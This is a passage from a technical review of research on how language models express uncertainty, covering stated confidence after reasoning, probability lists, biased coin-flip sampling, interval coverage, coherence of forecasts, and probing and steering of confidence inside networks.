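The results on factual questions are more telling, because reasoning barely changed how many the model got right but made its stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ten short answers use about as many tokens as one 200-token trace, so the comparison with semantic entropy is roughly fair in terms of compute. It is less fair in that each AUROC is calculated on a different set of answers. On mathematics, semantic entropy was used to flag the errors of a model that got only a quarter of the questions right.

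Podolak and Verma compare two explanations. The model may be able to read out a hidden level of confidence, or it may have no such level and have to explore its possible answers in text first. They favour the second, largely because stated confidence without reasoning had an AUROC of only 0.56 over all 270 questions. That figure understates what the model could do. It is lower than the score for either main type of question, which can happen when a model is no less confident on the type it gets wrong more often. On the 126 factual questions alone, the score was 0.66, about three standard errors above guessing. So the model's stated confidence carried a little information before it had written any reasoning.

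Podolak and Verma then tested whether the reasoning trace contained all the information behind DeepSeek's stated confidence. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read only the trace, listed the candidate answers in it and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the entropy of that prediction as a measure of the reader's uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure separated DeepSeek's correct answers from its incorrect ones about as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

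This doesn't establish that the two scores measure the same thing. Their rank correlation was 0.57, so they shared only about a third of their variation in ranking. The system prompt had also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. Podolak and Verma print an example about the location of the Fitzwilliam Museum in which the trace includes the remark "My confidence is high". A reader that relies on such remarks infers the stated confidence from an earlier statement of confidence, whose source remains unexplained.

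### An inner distribution or visible text?

The simplest explanation of the final percentage after a long trace is that it summarises the trace. SelfReflect, by Kirchhof and colleagues, offers some support. It tested the same distilled DeepSeek model and found that reasoning made the model's summaries match its samples less well (108 against 96). This is compatible with Podolak and Verma's result because they scored the model against the truth, and reasoning can help a model judge its answer without helping it describe the other answers it might have given.

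A trace is also a poor substitute for independent samples. Each new candidate depends on everything the model has already written, and writing "Wait" makes a rival answer more likely to follow, even if the model would never have given one otherwise. In the museum example, the model considered Oxford in its trace, dismissed it because Oxford has a different museum, the Ashmolean, and then answered "Cambridge" with 95% confidence. The model weighed a reason against Oxford, as someone checking an answer would, but this doesn't measure how often it would answer Oxford.

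The reasoning can also change the distribution the model is asked to describe. DeepSeek's accuracy on mathematics doubled with 200 tokens of reasoning, so its answers after reasoning must often have differed from its quick ones. An accurate description of the answers it gives after reasoning would be judged inaccurate if compared with its quick answers.

The trace still depends on the network's internal state. The network generated the candidates and the reasons, and it will probably list fewer serious rivals when it strongly favours one answer. The final number could therefore depend on the answer distribution indirectly, through the text. An experimenter could test whether the number comes from the text or from another source by editing the text. For example, they could add a paragraph in favour of Oxford, even on questions where the model never gives that answer. Lower stated confidence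 would mean that the number depends on the text, while no change would mean that it comes from something else.

### Lists that add up to one

Requiring the model to write a complete probability distribution gives its reasoning more structure. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (November 2025), Wang, Ma and Liu told models to list every possible answer and assign probabilities that sum to 1. On open questions, where nobody can list every answer, a "None of the above" option takes the remaining probability. The entry with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. They compared this with asking for one answer and a confidence in it, and with asking for two guesses whose probabilities didn't have to sum to 1.

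| Model and questions | Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | One confidence | 0.658 | 0.425 |
| | Two guesses | 0.655 | 0.393 |
| | Full list | 0.670 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | One confidence | 0.648 | 0.263 |
| | Two guesses | 0.734 | 0.178 |
| | Full list | 0.760 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions | One confidence | 0.679 | 0.277 |
| | Two guesses | 0.705 | 0.186 |
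| | Full list | 0.718 | 0.100 |

Asking for the full list cut calibration error by roughly half or more in all three cases, with almost no change in accuracy. Discrimination improved less evenly. GPT-4.1 became clearly better at ranking its multiple-choice answers, but Qwen3-4B hardly improved.

Much of the improvement in calibration comes from scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives St. Louis 95%, Chicago 60% and London 35%. These total 190%, and dividing by the total leaves St. Louis with 50%. An overconfident model will usually be better calibrated after this division, however it produced the numbers. Wang and colleagues tested this by dropping the requirement that the model's probabilities sum to 1 and doing the division themselves. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's calibration error fell from 0.391 to 0.145 after the division, compared with 0.202 when the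 model had to make the probabilities sum to 1 itself. GPT-4.1's error was also lower when the researchers did the division, at 0.109.

The model's own balancing did help on open questions, where GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.718 with it and 0.674 with mechanical division. The "none of the above" option mattered more for the weaker model. Removing it lowered Qwen3-4B's AUROC on open questions from 0.681 to 0.597, probably because the model couldn't name enough candidate answers and had to divide all the probability among those it had.

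The method hurt performance on olympiad mathematics. Qwen3-4B's AUROC fell from 0.741 when it gave one confidence to 0.653 when it gave a full list, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mathematical derivation leads the model to one result rather than a set of plausible alternatives. Further training recovered most of the lost performance.

All these scores measure agreement with the truth, so a list can do well on them without being faithful. Suppose a model lists St. Louis at 60%, Chicago at 25%, Paris at 10% and "None of the above" at 5%, while its samples are 70% St. Louis, 20% Chicago and 10% London. The list sums to 1 and includes the main rival, but Paris never appears in the samples and London is missing from the list. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, gives the size of the mismatch:

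$$TV=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$$

With London counted under "None of the above", the distance is 0.15. A tidy distribution can be much further off. If the model names St. Louis in every sample, the distance for the same list is 0.40.

Like a single percentage, the list is only one sample of text. To test whether such lists report the answer distribution, an experimenter would have to collect several for each question, average them, and compare the average with the model's answers to the same question asked without requesting a list.

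### When the right distribution is known

With trivia questions, an experimenter has to estimate the answer distribution from samples and has no independent figure for what it should be. With coin flips, the prompt can specify that figure. If it asks for a random draw that should come up 1 with a probability of 30%, about 30 of 100 replies should be 1.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, compared how well Llama 3.1 70B could recognise flips of a biased coin and how well it could produce them. For each of 11 probabilities from 0 to 1, they generated 100 flips with a computer program and asked the model whether the flips matched a given bias. The model usually rejected the wrong biases, and most of its mistakes were in rejecting the right one when chance had shifted the count slightly. The model then generated flips itself and judged them by the same test. These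 matched the requested bias far less often, except at 0 and 1, and contained too many 1s.

The prompt's wording had a large effect on the bias. Xiao and colleagues tried 101 probabilities with 100 draws each. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, the share of 1s missed the target by an average of 0.25. When it stated both probabilities, the average miss was 0.12 in the better of the two orders. A perfect random generator would miss by about 0.03 with this many draws. The best wording for Llama was not the best for every other model, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

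Their remedy was to have the model judge draws instead of making them. A program proposes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the model accepts or rejects each one so that the accepted draws have the right proportions. For a target of 30% ones, it should accept every 0 and three in seven of the 1s. This cut Llama's average error over four wordings from 0.20 to 0.06. The model still had to choose at random which 1s to accept, but part of the task was now assessing a given value, which it did better.

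These flips came from the models' default settings, which may sharpen the probabilities. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly. They told smaller open models that a coin lands on heads a stated percentage of the time. Base models mostly ignored this and gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever percentage was stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when told that the coin always lands on the same side.

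Example flips worked better than the description. Adding as few as three to the prompt moved the probabilities noticeably towards the right values, although even 100 did not remove the error. The updates broadly followed Bayes' rule. If a model begins as though it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails, then after *k* heads in *n* new flips its probability of heads should be

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

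A model that starts with a 70% chance of heads, with *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, should fall to 45% after two heads in ten flips and to about 25% after 20 heads in 100. Gupta and colleagues found that this rule fitted well if older flips counted for less than recent ones.

Their result has a parallel in SelfReflect. Given real samples, a model can describe the distribution they came from and shift its own output towards it. Without samples, it does much worse at producing a distribution from a description or describing its own distribution.

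### Which way the gap cuts

Later work has found the same gap outside coin flips, sometimes in a starker form. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), six target distributions called for a mixture of answers, but at a temperature of 1 the model gave its most common answer 98.7% of the time on average. Swapping the stated probabilities changed the most common answer from A to B but never produced a 30–70 split. When the same study had the model answer opinion questions in the role of various people, it gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of 100 combinations of person and question.

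*BehaviorBench* (2026) compares models' answers with the behaviour of human populations. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they described it in one reply than when the researchers sampled many individual replies. The two abilities were related, with a correlation of 0.51 between the models' rankings on them. But Centaur-70B, a model built to imitate human behaviour, ranked second at sampling and last at describing.

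This gap counts against reading stated confidence as a report of a probability distribution. If a model gives a coin's chance of heads as 70% and then prints "heads" in 99 out of 100 replies, the 70% is accurate for the coin but wrong for the model's own output. An accurate probability in a model's text is therefore no evidence that the figure came from the distribution the model samples from. The well-calibrated lists that Wang and colleagues obtained could likewise come from knowledge about the questions.

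The evidence is indirect, though, because the prompts in the coin studies were about a coin. A more direct test would be to ask the model how often it would itself reply "heads". A model that correctly answered "nearly always" would have some information about its own distribution, even if it imitated the coin badly.

The gap also weakens sampling agreement as a measure of the information a model has to base its answer on. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which trains models to give several answers with confidences in one reply, post-training often collapses a model's answer distribution onto a single answer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) treats the sampling as what needs fixing, and trains models to draw from a distribution stated in the prompt. If training has left a model answering "St. Louis" every time, SelfReflect will penalise it for mentioning Chicago. Mentioning Chicago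 would misrepresent the model's samples, but it might still help a user who wanted to check the answer.

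## Estimates, intervals and forecasts

When asked for a quantity, such as next year's shortfall in the silver supply, a model can express its uncertainty as a range, for example "between 80 and 150 million ounces, with 90% confidence". Researchers can then count how often such ranges contain the true value. They can also check forecasts of events before the outcome is known, by testing whether the probabilities a model gives to related events are consistent with each other.

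### How often a range contains the truth

A model's 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten. The share that do is their coverage. Absurdly wide ranges would have perfect coverage, so researchers also use a score that adds a range's width to a penalty for missing. If a range runs from *L* to *U* at confidence 1 − *α*, and the true value lies a distance *d* outside it, the score is

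$$(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

A lower interval score is better. At 90% confidence, each unit by which the true value falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width, and at 99% it adds as much as 200.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small commercial models on 500 estimation questions from a school science competition. One asked how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give the answer as a power of ten, which here is 13. On average, their 99% ranges contained the truth only 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed with the confidence level in the prompt:

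| Confidence requested | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

With 500 questions, the standard error is about two points, so the dip at 95% means little. The model seems to have written much the same range whichever percentage it was given, as we would expect if it wrote ranges out of habit.

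Newer models do adjust their ranges to the requested confidence level, but not enough. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about figures that appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. In a separate test without the search tool, three models gave wider ranges when asked for 95% confidence than when asked for 80%, but their coverage fell further short of the target at 95%. Leaving the percentage out of the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's coverage from 75% to 68%.

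The models did worst on large quantities. Most had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions where the models searched once to 65% where they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because the models search more on harder questions. If so, something in the models responds to difficulty and prolongs the search, but their ranges don't widen enough to keep coverage from falling.

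The paper also reports that every model gave wider ranges on questions where its estimates were further off. Part of that trend may come from the calculation, which divides both the width and the error by the true value. A question with a very small true value therefore gets a large figure for both, even if width and error are unrelated.

Ranges can also miss the true value when a model calculates them from data. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models analysed datasets to estimate causal effects, and their nominal 95% ranges contained the true effect 39% of the time. A poor choice of statistical method could cause these misses, so the result is weaker evidence about how well a model judges its own knowledge.

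### Stated ranges against the model's own numbers

The last column of the GPT-4o-mini table compares the model's stated ranges with its answer distribution. Epstein and colleagues had the model answer with only an integer and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They then added up the integers' probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total passed the requested level. If the model gave 13 a probability of 0.50, 12 a probability of 0.25 and 14 a probability of 0.17, the 90% range would be 12 to 14.

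At every confidence level, the ranges built from token probabilities contained the truth much more often than the stated ones. GPT-4o-mini would therefore have been better calibrated if it had reported its distribution. At 90%, however, the ranges built from token probabilities had a worse average score than the stated ones (33.3 against 27.9), probably because they were wider than they needed to be on many questions. At 95% and 99% they scored better. The comparison covers only this model because the other developers did not expose enough token probabilities.

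Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a full distribution but uses only a random slice of it in each run. If the slice holds a fraction *β* of the probability, a range that covers 1 − *α* of the slice covers *β*(1 − *α*) of the whole. With *β* = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5% for 90% ranges and 64.4% for 99% ranges, close to the constant coverage they observed.

Repeated runs would then contain information that no single range does. Ask for a 90% range many times, take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds, and the result should be the full 90% range. The slice begins at a random point between 0 and 1 − *β* of the distribution, so the *α*/2 quantile of the lower bounds falls at

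$$(1-\beta)\frac{\alpha}{2}+\beta\frac{\alpha}{2}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

This is an assumption about how models behave, and the researchers did not observe it inside a network. A model that always wrote ranges of its usual width would produce the same flat coverage. Asking the same question repeatedly could distinguish the two explanations. If the model draws on a different slice each time, its ranges should shift up and down from run to run, whereas a fixed habit could produce nearly the same range every time.

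There is direct evidence that, before a network writes a number, its activity contains a summary of the answers it might give. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations. They trained a probe to predict the spread of those samples from the network's activity before it wrote the first digit. On new series of the same kinds, the probe's 90% ranges contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples.

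The probe was less accurate on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained it on some real-world datasets and tested it on others, its 90% ranges contained 82% of the samples. For a probe trained only on artificial series, the figure was 68%. These are samples from the model itself, so coverage near 90% would show that the probe captures the spread of the model's predictions, but not that those predictions are accurate. The researchers also didn't ask Llama to state a range. A probe may be able to extract the spread even if the model can't state it.

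### A pair of forecasts that guarantees a loss

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass by December and, in a separate chat, a 50% chance that it won't. If these are its real probabilities, it should be willing to pay $0.60 for a contract worth $1 if the bill passes, and $0.50 for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The two contracts cost $1.10 together and exactly one will pay out, so the model loses $0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses the same two figures to illustrate it. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, someone could guarantee the model a loss by buying both contracts from it instead.

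A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. If a model gives a bill a 30% chance of passing by June and a 20% chance of passing by December, it would buy a $1 contract on June for $0.30 and sell one on December for $0.20. If the bill passes by June, the model receives $1 on the first contract and owes $1 on the second, so it loses at least $0.10 whether or not the bill passes.

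Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found early on that models break such rules in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind for forecasts, asking each question separately. They measured a violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by trading against the model's numbers. For an event with a stated probability of *p* and its negation with *q*, the guaranteed profit is

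$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

It is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. They counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01, about what 50% and 60% would give. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed often:

| Rule | Failed, prediction-market questions | Failed, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording doesn't change the probability | 56% | 53% |
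| A narrower event is no likelier than a broader one | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The rule in the third row is an inequality, so random variation breaks it only when the variation is larger than the real difference between the two events. The other three rules are equations, which an error in either direction can break. The lower rate in the third row therefore doesn't mean that the model understood that rule better.

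### Coherence in one chat and across chats

Filbry and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B on 30 sets of related questions each. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models' forecasts allowed a sure loss on more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the related questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma's forecasts allowed a sure loss on only one set.

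They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that carries over between chats. The result from the single chat is weak evidence for even a temporary set of beliefs, because a model that has already written "60%" for a claim can get "40%" for its negation by subtraction, without reading both numbers from a distribution. Separate chats are a better test because they remove this shortcut. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" for forecasters that answer each question independently.

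Token probabilities aren't necessarily more coherent than stated ones. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B to classify 160 texts and then to judge, for each of three labels, whether the label applied and whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.122 when the model stated them, and by 0.293 when the researchers used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation. The stated probabilities usually summed to about 1, but when they didn't, the error tended to be large.

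These questions were about texts, not forecasts, but they are relevant to the comparisons with token probability. If a model tends towards "no" whatever the question, its token probabilities partly measure that tendency. A stated probability that closely matched them would contain the same contradiction.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested a more demanding rule on seven frontier models. The probability that a bill passes should equal a weighted average of its probability if the governor supports it and its probability if the governor doesn't:

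$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)P(B)+P(A\mid \text{not }B)P(\text{not }B)$$

The least coherent model's error was about 4.5 times that of the most coherent one. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. Persistent violations were concentrated on particular questions, where they were also a sign that the model's answers were wrong.

### What coherence can and can't establish

If a model's stated probabilities all came from one distribution without error, they would be coherent, meaning that they would obey the rules of probability. Incoherence is therefore evidence that they don't come from a single distribution, but only if noise can't account for it.

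Noise alone can often make a model's forecasts inconsistent, even when they come from one coherent distribution. Suppose that, for each question, a model samples ten possible futures from such a distribution and reports the proportion in which the event happens. If a bill has a 50% chance of passing in that distribution, the stated probabilities of passing and not passing will add up to at least 0.1 more or less than 1 in 82% of pairs. o1-mini's failure rate was lower, at 58%, so it doesn't rule out a single distribution that the model reads noisily.

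Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation based on sampling. They asked models to estimate the probability of the same event repeatedly and found that the estimates varied most for events with middling probabilities. A count of random samples would show this pattern, because its variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). But any score limited to values between 0 and 1 has less room to vary near its ends, so the pattern suggests sampling but doesn't establish it.

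A better test is to repeat each question and check whether the violation is larger than the variation between repeats. Li and colleagues did this for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its average violation was 0.064, about five times what noise alone would produce, so averaging more runs wouldn't have made it coherent.

Coherence doesn't prove the opposite either. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, including those for negation and rewording. A model that uses a fixed rule to turn a question's wording into a number could pass more. As with the coin flips, even a detailed, coherent set of forecasts might describe the world but not how often the model would give each answer.

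Making forecasts coherent after the fact doesn't reliably make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's related forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. The two forecasts for the bill, 60% and 50%, illustrate why. At least one must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the numbers, and averaging them may make the better one less accurate. Improving accuracy may more readily improve coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training models on the outcomes of their forecasts also reduced coherence violations.

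### A single forecast or the average of many

The usual measure of a forecaster is the average Brier penalty, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. In late 2024, Paleka and colleagues cited several claims that systems based on language models rivalled human forecasters on sites such as Metaculus. At least one of these results, by Schoenegger and colleagues, came from an ensemble, which combines forecasts from several models.

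Averaging improves the score even if the individual forecasts stay the same. If a model gives forecasts *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for an event with outcome *y* (1 if it happens, 0 if not), then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-y)^2=(\bar q-y)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-\bar q)^2$$

Suppose a model's forecast for an event is 60% in one run and 80% in another, and the event happens. The squared-error penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The penalty for the average forecast of 70% is 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps most when the forecasts vary most.

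A good score for a system that averages a model's forecasts therefore doesn't show that a single "70%" in a chat window is reliable. The forecasts may centre on a sensible value while each one is quite noisy. The score for a single run is the one that applies to the number a user would see.

Forecast accuracy and coherence are correlated to some extent. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the conditional-probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier penalty on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on prediction-market questions but −0.36 on news questions. More capable models tend to be both more accurate and more coherent, which could explain part of the link.

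### Confidence on hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that the models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. People also tend to be too sure they are right.

A model whose stated confidence barely changes would also appear underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Suppose a model states 85% confidence on both an easy test and a hard one. If it gets 95% of the easy questions right, it is underconfident by 10 points, and if it gets 30% of the hard ones right, it is overconfident by 55 points. The pattern shows that confidence changes less than accuracy does, which could happen whether the model evaluates each answer weakly or not at all.

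Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions in which models give a confidence with every answer, can fall simply because models get more questions right. A model that gives 90% confidence throughout and gets 10% right has a calibration error of 80 points. If a later model also gives 90% throughout but gets half the questions right, the error falls to 40 points without any improvement in discrimination. A falling error is evidence of better self-assessment only if discrimination improves too, or if stated confidence falls on the questions the model still gets wrong.

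### Confidence in ratings

Researchers also use models to turn texts into numbers, often without any correct figure to check them against. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different developers assess 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The models rated qualities such as sentiment, clarity and political risk, and gave a confidence score with each rating. About 30% of the confidence scores were exactly 0.80.

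The models often disagreed. Averaged over 13 measures, the rank correlation between two models' ratings was 0.52. The correlation fell to 0.48 when both models were at or above their own median confidence, and to 0.33 under the strictest definition of high confidence. It should have risen if confidence reflected how dependable a rating was. Boustanifar and Mansouri also found that a model's confidence barely predicted how far its rating was from the consensus of the seven models.

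The falling correlation is less damaging than it looks, because models may be most confident about calls that deserve similar ratings, and a narrower spread of ratings lowers a correlation by itself. The failure to predict distance from the consensus is harder to explain away, although a model that departs from the consensus could be right.

One call suggests why a model's confidence might not reflect its disagreement with another model. Best Buy's managers discussed the possible effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and rated the political risk at 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion but rated the risk at 0.00. The models applied different definitions of political risk to the same evidence. Each could have repeated its own rating every time and been faithfully confident in it, because a model's answer distribution contains no information about how another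 model defines the term.

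## Tracing stated confidence inside the network

Comparing a model's outputs hasn't shown whether its stated confidence is an evaluation of the answer, a report of the answer distribution or a habit. With an open model, researchers can look inside the network for the source of the stated confidence. For every token it reads, a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a quantity such as stated confidence. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Attention lets each token draw on earlier ones, and attention blocking cuts that link between two chosen positions.

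A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may never use it. Steering, patching and blocking change the network's activity, so they can show whether the stated number depends on that information.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues used all these methods on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They showed it trivia questions with the short answers it had given earlier. Each answer was followed by a line break and then an instruction to rate the answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the instruction. If those activations already contain a rating, the network computed it before processing the instruction.

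To build a steering vector, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Both effects were strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the reporting position, the last token before the model writes its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities of the answer's first token.

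They then copied the line-break activations from one question into another of similar length. Suppose the model rates "St. Louis" as almost certain. If the line break carries the rating, inserting activations from an answer it rated low should lower the rating, even though the question and answer in the prompt stay the same. These swaps did move ratings towards the rating of the answer the activations came from, in both directions, and by more than swaps between two answers with similar ratings. So the line break carries information about confidence that isn't tied to one answer, though that information could be as simple as how familiar the subject is.

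Blocking attention traced the route. For this experiment, the researchers used a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

| Connection blocked | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22–28 |
| From the line break to the reporting position | about 21% | 30–36 |
| From the question and answer to the reporting position | about 10% | – |
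| From the token after the line break to the reporting position (control) | about 10% | – |

The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the reporting position. Blocking the reporting position's direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which counts against the idea that the model computes its confidence only when asked.

Other routes must exist, because about four in five ratings stayed the same whichever link the researchers blocked. In the patching experiment, replacing the answer with an uninformative average lowered confidence to the lowest class, and restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered only 24.3% of the lost confidence. With the longer ten-class prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the reporting position had no effect, probably because the hundred or more tokens of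 instructions in between also relayed the information. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored rating as the dominant mechanism in their experiments, but not the only one.

They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, was partly different, in that information about its confidence built up along the reasoning trace and was strongest at the end. Swapping activations at the line break still shifted its ratings, but disabling the line break had no more effect than disabling the token after it, presumably because the trace held the same information. A reasoning model can therefore draw directly on its trace when it rates its confidence.

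### What the 38% measures

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored rating simply reflects token probability. They summarised the logarithms of each answer's token probabilities in six ways: the average, the minimum, the maximum, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the line-break activations from layer 40 explained a further 38.0%:

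$$R^2_{\text{unique}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{six}}=0.48-0.10=0.38$$

The paper also reports an *R*² near 0.75 for the line break, from a separate analysis that predicts stated confidence from the activations alone, without controlling for token probability. One analysis uses a fixed penalty on large probe weights, and the other uses a penalty tuned for a different position. With 5,376 activations and only 3,000 questions, the penalty matters a great deal, and the difference in penalties may explain much of the gap between 0.48 and 0.75.

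The choice of layer also makes the 38.0% harder to interpret. In the blocking experiment, the reporting position drew on the line break mainly in layers 30 to 36, before the network had computed layer 40. So the probe at layer 40 measures some information that appears too late to reach the reporting position by the route the researchers traced.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the unexplained variance as a sign that the model makes a second-order evaluation of its answer. But the variance could also come from the model's distribution over answers. The six summaries describe only the string that the model wrote, which had a probability of 0.4 in the Olympics example, while the answer had a probability of 0.7. Activations that tracked the 0.7 would explain variance that token probability missed, but the stated number would still report the model's distribution. The study didn't compare the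 activations with repeated samples, so its result doesn't rule this out. Some of the variance could also reflect the difficulty of the question, or a preference for certain ratings unrelated to knowledge.

### Does the extra part predict correctness?

If the extra variance reflected only style, it wouldn't help to separate right answers from wrong ones. At first sight, it doesn't help much. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, and its average token probability had 0.75. A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), found 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for average token probability.

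A rough calculation suggests that most of what makes stated confidence useful lies in the part that token probability doesn't explain. Gemma answered 75.5% of the follow-up's questions correctly. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, token probability's AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 with correctness. The first paper gives a correlation of at most 0.29 between average token probability and stated confidence. If stated confidence predicted correctness only through its link with token probability, its correlation with correctness would be about 0.29 × 0.39 = 0.11, and its AUROC would be about 0.58. Its actual AUROC is 0.74, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36. Under the same assumptions, combining the two scores would raise the AUROC to about 0.81. Fitting both scores together and predicting correctness on new questions would test this directly.

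That part could still be a sense of which questions are hard, and a habit of lowering the number on obscure subjects would provide the same information. The follow-up offers some evidence that it is more than that. The researchers showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was right. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence was fairly good at it (0.74). Kumaran and colleagues say this rules out a first-order account. It does show that stated confidence and the later verdict share a source that token probability doesn't reflect. But both are judgments by the same model, and a tendency to trust familiar names could affect both.

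When Gemma answered again after judging its first answer, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Both attempts used greedy decoding, so the gain didn't come from random sampling. For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe at the line break could predict to a limited extent which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.61), while stated confidence barely could (0.52). The probe still helped after the researchers controlled for an estimate of whether the model could answer the question at all. This suggests that after a wrong answer, the activations contain some information about whether the model can find the right one, which its stated confidence barely conveys.

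Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a separate evaluation. A summary of the answer distribution could produce the same result, because a wrong answer with one likely alternative should be easier to correct than one with fifty unlikely alternatives. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could sample many answers to each question and check whether the probe still predicts successful corrections among questions with a similar spread of answers.

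### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

A model's activations contain some information about its accuracy before it writes an answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) sampled 50 answers to each question from small open models and recorded the share that were correct. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt had a correlation of 0.80 with this accuracy, after they sorted the accuracies into bins. Its *R*² on new questions reached 0.55. They prompted the model only for an answer, without mentioning confidence.

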